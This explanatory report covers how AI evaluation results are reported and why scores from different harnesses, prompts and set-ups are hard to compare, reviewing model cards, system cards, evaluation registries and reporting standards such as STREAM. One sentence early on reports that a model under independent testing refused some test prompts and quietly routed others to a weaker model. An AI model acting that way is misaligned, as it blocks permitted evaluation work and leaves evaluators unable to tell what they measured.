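# Standardised and continuously updated reporting of AI model evaluations

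## What an evaluation result is and where it is published

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can or will do. The term covers both the questions and how testers run and score the test. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers apply to many models. MMLU, for example, is a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A harness is the software that gives the model the tasks and scores its answers. AI developers, academics, government institutes and independent testing groups all run evaluations and publish the results in many formats.

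Several groups have proposed more uniform reporting of AI evaluations because a benchmark score means very little on its own. In the most complete version, every report would contain the same items in a form that software can read, its authors would update it when the facts changed, and anyone could find it in a shared public collection. Systems of this kind already exist for drugs, clinical trials and software flaws.

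### What a single score depends on

Suppose a developer announces that model X scores 71% on benchmark Y. To interpret that score, a reader needs its metadata: the exact model version, the test items, the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, the number of attempts, the harness, the scoring rule and who ran the test.

Even the model's identity can be unclear. In 2025 a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to please human voters appeared in the rankings of LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena said afterwards that Meta should have made this clearer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a news article, reports that when independent testers evaluated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the system refused some test prompts and routed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the testers could not readily tell which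 model had produced the score. Many companies host openly downloadable models, and the choice of host can also affect the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran several such models through different hosts and found that some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones, which lowered the scores.

The test items under one benchmark name can also vary. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of trouble with the test infrastructure. If model X's 71% came from 477 items, its score on the full set could be between 67.7% and 72.3%, depending on the 23 missing ones. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to an accuracy figure published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis for an "advanced math" portion of a 500-question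 version of the benchmark.

Prompts and sampling settings are harder to judge because their effect on scores ranges from very small to large. Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how randomly the model chooses words. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found four different prompt templates and default temperatures between 0 and 1. When it varied prompt and temperature on one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread is within chance for so short a test, since a score of 71% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.71 × 0.29 / 198), or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 77%. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that changing temperature and a related setting moved four models' scores by at most 1.6 points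 on two benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that prompts had a much larger effect on a cybersecurity test whose harness reads only the last line of each answer. Switching among three styles of prompt moved ten models' scores by a median of 7 points and a maximum of 40.

The harness does more for agents, which are models that work through many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. It supplies the tools and determines what the model sees at each step and when to retry or stop. Developers often call this layer a scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Six leading models tested with the standard harness differed by only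 4.9 points. They conclude that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models. The harness mattered much less on *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information. The average effect of any harness there stayed within 0.7 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2. Hardware can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 6-point gap on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the tightest and loosest limits on computing resources, with the same model and harness. Evaluators call the prompting, tools and effort used to bring out a model's best performance elicitation. A reader who knows nothing about the elicitation cannot tell whether 71% is close to model X's limit.

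The number of attempts changes what the percentage means. A model with an independent 34% chance of solving each task on each try would reach 71% if the tester gave it three tries and counted the best one, since 1 − 0.66³ is about 0.71. Repeated runs also show how much a score varies by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a rerun of 15 simulated customer-service tasks with an identical set-up, in which the average rose from 0.733 to 0.867, equivalent to solving two more tasks.

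Scoring rules can change results more than any of this. On a multiple-choice test, the harness can either have the model write out an answer or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* compares both methods on one security benchmark. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, so the model that scores higher depends on the method. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats answer extraction as part of the benchmark's definition. Scoring also affects tests of harmful behaviour. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), swapping the scorer changed the estimated rate of unsafe answers more than swapping the prompts did.

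Finally, results differ in who ran the test. First-party results come from the model's developer, and third-party results come from someone independent of it. Developers have an interest in reporting high scores, but this seems to distort scores little on GPQA at least, where Epoch AI found that most developers' figures agreed closely with its own independent runs.

The invented claim, with its metadata, might read as follows. The developer of model X ran the version dated 12 March once on each of the 198 questions in benchmark Y, at temperature 1 and without tools. The developer used a named release of a public harness and that harness's standard prompt. The model wrote out its answers, and the harness marked 141 of the final answer letters correct, or 71%, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

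### Where results appear and who reads them

Customers and journalists usually see evaluation results in the blog post that launches a model. Anthropic's post for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a table comparing them with other leading models. OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Developers often also publish a system card, a longer report on the model and its safeguards. Safety researchers and policy staff read it for the tests of dangerous abilities and bad behaviour.

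Academic papers typically introduce a benchmark and report scores for the models available at the time. Leaderboards rank many models on one or a few benchmarks, and engineers consult them when choosing a model. Some websites collect results more widely. Epoch AI's benchmarking hub, for example, is intended for researchers, practitioners and policymakers, and combines the organisation's own runs with figures from official leaderboards and other primary sources. The most detailed sources are harness logs, the files that a harness writes as it runs, which can hold every question, answer and score. Few people other than evaluators have much use for the raw logs.

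These readers want different information about the same result. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Nearly all the technical evaluators mentioned the settings they would need to rerun a test. The policy staff all asked who had reported the result and wanted a plain statement of what it meant.

### From model cards to system cards

The best-known attempt to standardise the format of such information is *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written by a group based mainly at Google. It proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. The group was responding to failures that had surfaced only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems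 made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

A model card has nine suggested sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The model details include the version and how it differs from earlier ones. Mitchell and colleagues mainly asked for test results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups. They filled in two cards as examples, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. Each detector performs a single task, whereas general-purpose models can be used for hundreds. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the template does not prescribe how to link each ability to its benchmark, prompt and metric, and has no dedicated place for safety tests.

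System cards were developed because a product such as Instagram's feed combines many models with other software, and a card for one model cannot explain what the whole product does. In February 2022, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues proposed a document that would describe the components and how they interact, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*. Meta published a pilot card for Instagram's feed ranking and introduced it in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). Meta expected the card to need continuous updates because its systems changed constantly, and it was considering a time stamp to show when the card was last updated.

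OpenAI adopted the name "system card" but used it for a different purpose. Meta had wanted to show ordinary users how a product worked, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from 2023, mostly reports what testers found when they looked for dangers and what OpenAI did about them, including measures outside the model such as usage policies and monitoring for abuse. It credits both model cards and system cards in a footnote, as does the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. The GPT-4 document describes both an early version with few safeguards and the launch version, so readers have to check which version each finding concerns. Later cards cover more topics. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports how well the model resists attacks while it works as an agent, and includes an alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

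### Five properties that can come apart

The phrase "standardised, continuously updated reporting" covers five separate properties: agreed content, machine-readable form, updating, a registry and an obligation to report. A reporting system can have any one of these without the others.

Agreed content means that reports cover the same items. Model cards come close to having only this property. Many developers follow the same list of sections, but they write the cards in prose and nobody has to publish one. Even the agreement on content is loose. According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a US government report, documents citing the same template vary widely in breadth and depth.

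A machine-readable report has a structure that lets software extract and compare each field without interpreting prose. It normally follows a schema, a formal list of fields with their types and allowed values. Harness logs have had such a structure for years, but each major harness uses its own format, which is incompatible with the others. A log can also stay on a private server and never be published.

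A living report is one that its authors revise after publication, with dated versions and a record of the changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that a living report does not need a common format. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and added entries to its change log six days later, including one saying that OpenAI had clarified how its alignment tests worked and expanded on their limits. The card is still a prose document whose contents OpenAI chose.

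A registry is a maintained public collection of records with stable identifiers and rules for entry and correction. An archive that gave every system card a permanent number would qualify, even if no two cards covered the same topics. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository that combines a public collection with a schema and holds results for more than 22,000 models. The repository accepts incomplete records, and contributing is voluntary. The maintainers do not rewrite accepted records, and they handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions.

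A law can require reporting without specifying the format or requiring publication. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing of the general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A legislature could impose a similar duty and require only a confidential written report to a regulator, which the public would never see and software could not compare with another company's.

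### The case for shared, updated reports

Supporters of the full package rarely set out their reasoning in one place, but it comes to five premises.

1. Readers cannot now compare evaluation results from different sources. Batzner and colleagues cite the LLaMA 65B model, for which two different harnesses produced MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8.
2. This harms decisions. Companies use scores to choose models, and regulators and scientists rely on them too. Reuel and colleagues argue that these readers bear the cost of fragmented reporting, while the people who develop the evaluations do not.
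3. Agreed content and an agreed form would repair the problem. If every score came with the same metadata in the same fields, a reader or a program could see whether two scores came from the same test.
4. Reports go out of date, because developers change their models and testers change their benchmarks and harnesses. A report that was complete on the day of release therefore needs revision, and readers need a place to find the current version.
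5. Someone will supply the records and maintain them. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everyone needs and no single organisation has enough reason to build alone; they rely on volunteers, automatic conversion of existing files and partnerships with industry.

The conclusion is that evaluators should publish results in a common, machine-readable form, keep them current and deposit them in a shared registry. Someone who thinks that most reports stay accurate for as long as anyone needs them could accept the common format but see no need to pay for updates. Someone who doubts the fifth premise because they expect developers to withhold the data may want a legal duty to report, or may decide that the registry is not worth building.

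## How scattered and incomplete current reporting is

The case for shared reports starts from the premise that readers cannot compare evaluation results from different sources. Much of the evidence on this comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a research community that runs two linked projects. Every Eval Ever collects published results in a common format, and Evaluation Cards marks what is missing from those records.

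In June 2026 Reuel and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to audit 101,955 results contributed by 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Software converted some results from harness logs and copied others from leaderboards, and volunteers submitted more. Because sources spell the names of models and benchmarks differently, a program had to match records that referred to the same model or benchmark.

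### Missing test settings

Reuel and colleagues checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one setting. For most benchmarks, the check covered only two settings: temperature, which was missing from 93.9% of combinations, and maximum output length, missing from 95.6%. For tests of agents, the check also covered two fields describing the agent's plan and its limits, and no record of an agent test had either.

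If a report omits the temperature, others can still rerun the test at the model's default, and the earlier experiments with temperature suggest that they will often get much the same score. The output limit can matter more, because a model that reaches it before answering gets no credit.

A record that includes the temperature and output limit may still be far from enough to reproduce a result. Batzner and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public test suite from Stanford University, and compared the scores question by question. On a benchmark about matching product listings, the same procedure selected different examples in the rerun because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. Neither setting would have revealed this change. On a reasoning benchmark, the published answers of the model Pythia were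 blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores.

### Thin documentation of benchmarks

The audit by Reuel and colleagues also checked the benchmarks' own documentation for 28 items, such as a benchmark's goals, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of the 28 (10.7%).

This is weak evidence about the people who write benchmarks, because most of the 28 items come from a separate program that uses a language model to read a benchmark's paper and dataset page and write a summary card. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the 64 with cards had 93% of the items and the rest had 11%. The median benchmark evidently has no card, so the 10.7% mostly reflects how many benchmarks the program had covered. The high scores have a weakness too, because the program checks its cards for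 accuracy but not for omissions.

### How often results have a second source

For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers have no second score to compare. This is unsurprising for most of these models, since few people have a reason to test an obscure model twice. Batzner and colleagues found thousands of little-used models and benchmarks in their collection. More organisations report results for well-known models and benchmarks. Nineteen had published results for GPT-5, and 41% of the 401 models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had scores from two or more organisations.

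Independent results were scarcest on agent benchmarks, where developers were the only source for 15.1% of results, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A second test would be especially useful for agents because the harness can shift their scores by many points.

Reuel and colleagues checked how often organisations reported scores for the same model and benchmark that differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a percentage scale. Roughly 900 pairings of a model and a benchmark had more than one reporter, and 7.2% of them, or about 65, had such a disagreement. But organisations testing the same model on the same benchmark can publish different metrics, or results for different parts of the test, and these scores cannot be compared. Only 181 groups had scores for the same metric from more than one organisation, and 94 of those (51.9%) exceeded the threshold. These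 94 groups fall within only about 65 pairings because one pairing can contain several groups. Most of the 900 pairings thus seem to count as free of disagreement only because their scores could not be compared.

When two comparable scores exist, they disagree about half the time, but the sample is small and some of the disagreements may be false. In a hand check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the matching program matched 98.3% of the model names correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmark names. In one example from the audit, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different models. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations,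 which could reflect different levels of reasoning effort. The 5% threshold also doesn't allow for chance, and scores from two identical runs of a short test can differ by more than that.

### Why the website has different figures

The figures on the project's website differ from these. In November 2026 the front page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, put the share of results with undisclosed settings at 78% and the rate of disagreement between parties at 21%.

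Both the data and the definition had changed. The number of combinations had risen from 50,461 to 134,652. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, the software now checks for up to eight items, including the harness, its version and the part of the test set used. The new check is broader but more lenient. A record with no temperature passes if it has a related sampling setting, and tests scored from the model's probabilities are exempt from the items on sampling and output length. The agent-specific items apply only if the record indicates that the test involved an agent, so an agent test whose record doesn't show this isn't checked for them.

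The fall from 96.5% to 78% is therefore not evidence that testers have become more open. The 5% rule has not changed, so the fall in disagreement must come from the new data or from changes in how the software groups results. A single contribution can be large enough to shift such averages. For example, one family of tests, aiXamine, has 311 benchmarks on the site. Under both definitions, nearly all the results that fail the check lack an output limit.

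### Gaps in the records and gaps in the reports

All these figures describe the coalition's records, where a field can be empty even if the original report contains the information. Batzner and colleagues measured how often each field in Every Eval Ever was filled in, giving equal weight to each of 31 source formats.

| Field | Average share of records with a value |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
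| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

If every row counts equally instead, the inference platform is missing or marked unknown in 98% of rows. This share is much higher than the table suggests because the sources that supply the most rows tend to leave that field empty.

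The two lowest figures show that a field can be empty even when the information exists. The download page of an openly downloadable model normally lists its licence and number of parameters, and Evaluation Cards fetches parameter counts from a catalogue of such pages. Whoever made the original record did not copy this information into it.

Test settings can go missing in the same way. Reuel and colleagues show a record of GPT-4o's HELM results that software extracted from the leaderboard's summary file. The record lists the harness version as "unknown". Yet HELM is open-source and publishes question-level records of its runs, which Batzner and colleagues used in their reproduction attempt.

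Developers probably disclose more than the audit's harshest finding suggests. For 180 pairings with results from both the developer and an independent tester, the developers' records had on average 0.0% of the basic settings, and the independent testers' records had 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap in reporting is more severe when developers report on themselves. But developers describe some of their settings in footnotes and system cards, which a program that copies a table of scores would miss. A rate of exactly zero across 180 pairings is probably due more to the copying than to the developers. The overall figures mainly describe leaderboards and outside testers, because independent parties accounted for 92% of combinations on the website in November.

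The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats every absent field as "a claim not made". That is unfair to a developer who published the setting in a PDF when it is missing from the record. Finding out how often this happens would require checking the original reports for the fields missing from a sample of records. The hand check by Reuel and colleagues covered only name matching.

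### Scattered or never published

Studies of model cards have found many cases where information is public but hard to find, and many where it was never published. A common format can help readers find published information, but it cannot supply what is missing.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. All of this information is public, but without an agreed list of headings, a program that looks for "Intended use" will miss information on how to use a model when it appears under any of the other 96 names.

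About a third of the same 100 cards had nothing on safety evaluation, and around 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's workings. Some of the developers may never have done this work, in which case they would have had nothing to enter in a standard form.

Mamirov and colleagues also scored the documentation of 50 models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most other providers scored below 60%. These scores deserve much less weight than the counts of section names. For each item, a program searched the web, and three language models classified the information it found as detailed, superficial or absent by majority vote. All three judged the same search results, so voting could not correct the error if the search missed a document. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human judges. The whole exercise cost less than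 $3, or under a tenth of a cent per judgement. They describe the scoring scheme as having 23 subsections, but their table of scores lists 36.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no model card and fewer than 15% report an accuracy figure. They note that automatic summaries cannot recover information missing from the documentation. Many of the site's 1.5 million models are presumably experiments that nobody else uses, so a missing card often does no harm. But Horwitz and colleagues found that many of the most popular models also lack details of their training data or performance.

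### LLaMA 65B on MMLU

Two well-documented cases show how comparisons go wrong. The first was in 2023, when Meta's LLaMA 65B got a far lower MMLU score on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. To find out why, Hugging Face ran three implementations of the benchmark on the same models and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the benchmark's original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the implementation the leaderboard used, a harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

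All three used the same questions, with five worked examples before each. The prompts differed slightly. The EleutherAI harness left out a line naming the topic and added the word "Choices". The scoring methods differed more than the prompts did.

- The original code compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as its answer.
- HELM had the model generate its answer from its whole vocabulary, so the model got no credit if it preferred some other word to all four letters.
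- The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it, so the wording of the options could affect the result.

The gap between MMLU scores on the EleutherAI harness and on HELM varied by model, so readers could not correct for it by adding 15 points to every harness score. Falcon 40B scored only 4.4 points lower on the harness than on HELM. It trailed LLaMA 65B by 6.6 points on HELM but led it by 3.9 on the harness. An older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, scored higher on the harness than on HELM. The harness's contributors soon removed this discrepancy by changing its MMLU code to match the original, but similar ones persist. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes differences of up to 20 points between nominally identical evaluations as not uncommon.

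If both scores had come with the name and version of the harness, readers would have known not to compare them. They would still have had to rerun the test to find out what LLaMA 65B would score under the other method.

For some metrics, metadata does let readers convert between scores calculated in different ways. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text and equals e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity for Llama 2 7B of 5.47 when N counts tokens, the word fragments that models read, and 8.79 when N counts words. L is the same in both cases, so the word figure equals the token figure raised to the power of the number of tokens per word, here about 1.28. A reader who knows that ratio can convert either figure into the other.

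### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

Developers' launch reports also used inconsistent set-ups for SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's set-up kept changing after that, and other developers used their own.

| Model | Problems | Runs averaged | Set-up |
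|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | reasoning apparently off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | reasoning on |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini on | 477 | 4, where stated | first attempt counts in each run |
| Gemini 3 | apparently 500 | 10 | command line, file tool and submit tool |

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 nevertheless puts scores from different set-ups side by side in one table.

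The number of runs matters least, because averaging more runs reduces noise but doesn't systematically raise or lower a score. For a model that solves about 80% of 500 problems, chance variation between runs gives a five-run average a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The 23 problems missing from OpenAI's runs can matter more, since they leave the full score uncertain by up to 4.6 points. Reasoning may matter more still, but readers cannot calculate its effect from the published figures. These uncertainties are large compared with the progress readers were trying to measure. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

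Most of the details in the table were public, but scattered across footnotes, system cards and separate notes on method. A common format would have made the differences obvious. Some details were harder to find or missing. For example, Google published little about its evaluation method for Gemini 2.5.

Even complete, uniform reports of the harness, settings and number of runs would not have made the scores trustworthy, because they would not have revealed two faults. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. It also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts from memory.

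### Whether decisions suffer

The second premise is that poor reporting harms the people who rely on the results. Reuel and colleagues base this partly on their 12 interviews, in which people described frustrations and welcomed the new tool. One policy worker called the time it would save "huge". But the interviewers recruited people through their own networks and began by introducing Evaluation Cards. When they asked what was hardest about comparing models, they suggested a lack of standard formats as a possible answer. Such interviews can show what users want, but they are poor evidence of how often bad reporting leads to a bad decision.

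There is better evidence for the burden on researchers. Batzner and colleagues note that large analyses of evaluation results can require weeks of data preparation. They estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the more expensive tests of agents. Nobody would need to rerun them all, so the estimate does not measure what a shared collection would save, but rerunning even a small part would be expensive.

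Scattered and incomplete reporting could mislead companies choosing a model. In 2023, a buyer comparing LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B on MMLU would have picked LLaMA using scores from one evaluation harness and Falcon using scores from another. Batzner and colleagues give a newer example from CocoaBench, a test of agents, where two agent harnesses, Codex and OpenClaw, reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and on average faster. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to prefer Codex. Neither example involves an actual buyer who chose badly, and large customers can run their own tests before they commit.

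Governments have mostly asserted, rather than shown, that scattered and incomplete reporting harms regulation. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), describes transparency about evaluations as an emerging prerequisite for accountable governance. This is plausible, but the paper does not identify a regulator who misjudged a risk because two scores were not comparable. Researchers could test the claim more directly by giving officials or buyers the same scores with and without the metadata and seeing whether their choices changed.

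Developers also use evaluation results to make decisions about safety and release. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed evaluations can distort its safety cases and research priorities. As an example, it describes how it abandoned SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation when an audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The mistaken recommendation came from the quality of the test, since OpenAI had its own logs and did not depend on anyone else's report.

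## Agreeing on what a report must contain

A content standard lists the information that every evaluation report must include, such as the model version, the number of test items and the scoring rule. It does not prescribe a file format, so a developer can meet the standard in ordinary prose.

Content standards govern the quality of the report, not the quality of the test. Suppose a developer gives a model 20 easy questions about chemistry, has a second model mark the answers and never checks the marks against a human expert's. If the developer discloses all this, the report is good even though the test is poor. Under STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, a developer who never checked the automatic marker can get full credit on that point by admitting it and briefly explaining why. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) accept in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a report can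 comply even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to notice. A high STREAM score therefore means that readers can judge the test, but it is not evidence that the test was sound or the model safe.

Developers can also disclose only the faults they know about, which at first did not include the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

### What the main proposals document

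Researchers published at least four content standards for AI evaluations in 2025, and each documents something different.

An EvalCard summarises one model's results on about a page. It lists the languages and the types of input and output tested, then gives the benchmark, metric and score for each ability. Separate sections cover safety tests and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues based the format on a review of 68 papers and tried it on three models, mostly finding gaps in what the developers had published. The developer of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, said in its launch post that training covered 119 languages but did not say which had been tested. Dhar and colleagues counted 63 languages in the benchmarks it cited. For OLMo 2, an open American model, the only safety result was an average of 80.6 across six datasets, so readers could not tell how it performed on any particular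 risk. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, the team found 13 scores but could not establish the metric for any of them.

The Gemini card also shows a flaw in the format. EvalCards have one column for scores from zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples, and another for "alternative prompting". When Dhar and colleagues could not find out how a developer had prompted the model, they put the score in the second column. All 13 Gemini scores are in that column, so a reader could easily conclude that Google had used special prompts throughout. A third column for unknown prompts would prevent this. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and have not yet tested it with readers.

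*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a form for documenting the evaluation method instead of the model. The form, developed at Meta, has 27 questions, some of them mandatory, about who made the evaluation, what it measures, where its data came from, how scoring works and what evidence there is that the results are reliable. The sample factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, includes a warning that the test cases are public, so models may have seen them in training. A benchmark's creators need to fill in the form only once, and any number of model cards can then refer to it. Wide use would help with the sparse benchmark documentation that Reuel and colleagues found. But a factsheet doesn't describe any particular run of the test, so it would not have shown which harness produced a given score.

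The third proposal, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), concerns the testers and the conditions they worked under. Its premise is that a technically careful evaluation can still mislead readers who do not know those conditions. A group that had a few days with the public version of a model can rule out much less than one that had months and a version without safeguards. An audit card therefore covers six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors must also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations. The card can be a section of an existing system card.

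Staufer and colleagues used this template to score 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 on leading models. They gave each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluation covered and 1.15 for how it worked, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, payment and conflicts of interest. None of the reports specified what kind of change to the model would make the findings obsolete.

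The sample includes seven reports from outside testers, who were METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American AI safety institutes. All seven scored zero on integrity. The scores measure only disclosure, so the testers may well have been independent, but readers could not have checked this from the reports. The omission may matter less when developers test their own models, as they did in most of the sample, because that conflict of interest is obvious. Of the 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only eight called for disclosure about integrity and only two for disclosure about access.

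STREAM covers more of the evaluation process than the other three but applies to far fewer tests.

| Proposal | What one document describes | Contents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | a model's results | abilities, languages, scores, safety tests | 68 papers |
| Eval Factsheets | an evaluation method | 27 questions in five sections | hundreds of existing evaluations |
| Audit Cards | an audit and its conditions | six features and three principles | 25 papers and 10 interviews |
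| STREAM | a model's tests for chemical and biological dangers | 28 criteria in six groups | an earlier checklist and 23 expert reviewers |

### How STREAM works

Leading developers test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and cite the results when deciding which safeguards a model needs. STREAM's first version is for benchmarks that test this. It does not fully cover red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, or uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help.

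The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a late draft to grade two real reports, and the authors reworded criteria the graders had interpreted differently.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of required information |
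|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | the danger in question; scores that would rule it in or out; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | number of questions; answer format; who wrote and checked the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | exact model version; active safeguards; prompts and tools |
| Performance | 3 | average or maximum score; uncertainty; number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | human experts' scores and qualifications, or reasons for having none |
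| Interpretation | 5 | the developer's conclusion; results that would have changed it; time staff had to consider the results before release |

At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. Three apply only when people mark the answers, and three only when a model does. Another three apply only to tests with a human baseline, and two only to tests without one.

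A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting the further requirements as well. For elicitation, the developer must describe the prompts, the sampling strategy and any tools or scaffold to earn half a point, and add details such as the temperature and the limits on output or time to earn the full point. Nearly all the records that Reuel and colleagues audited lacked at least one such setting. McCaslin and colleagues regard a report as sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

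All the information must be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human expert scores but the developer's report does not, the developer gets no credit for them. This is strict, because the scores are public and the report could simply link to them. But much of the trouble with SWE-bench Verified came from details being scattered across footnotes and separate papers, and copying a human score into a report takes only a sentence.

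Some details of these tests could help someone build a weapon. A developer may leave them out of the public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Graders then treat the criterion as met. For example, if a developer does not want to publish its methods for getting round a model's safeguards, an institute could review them and confirm that the testers made a serious attempt. Readers still have to trust the institute and trust that it saw enough, and the findings on audit cards suggest that outside testers seldom describe their access in detail.

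### Three system cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent the grades to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

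For 16 of the 23 criteria that can apply to a single test, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. Individual tests met far fewer of the criteria.

- In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.
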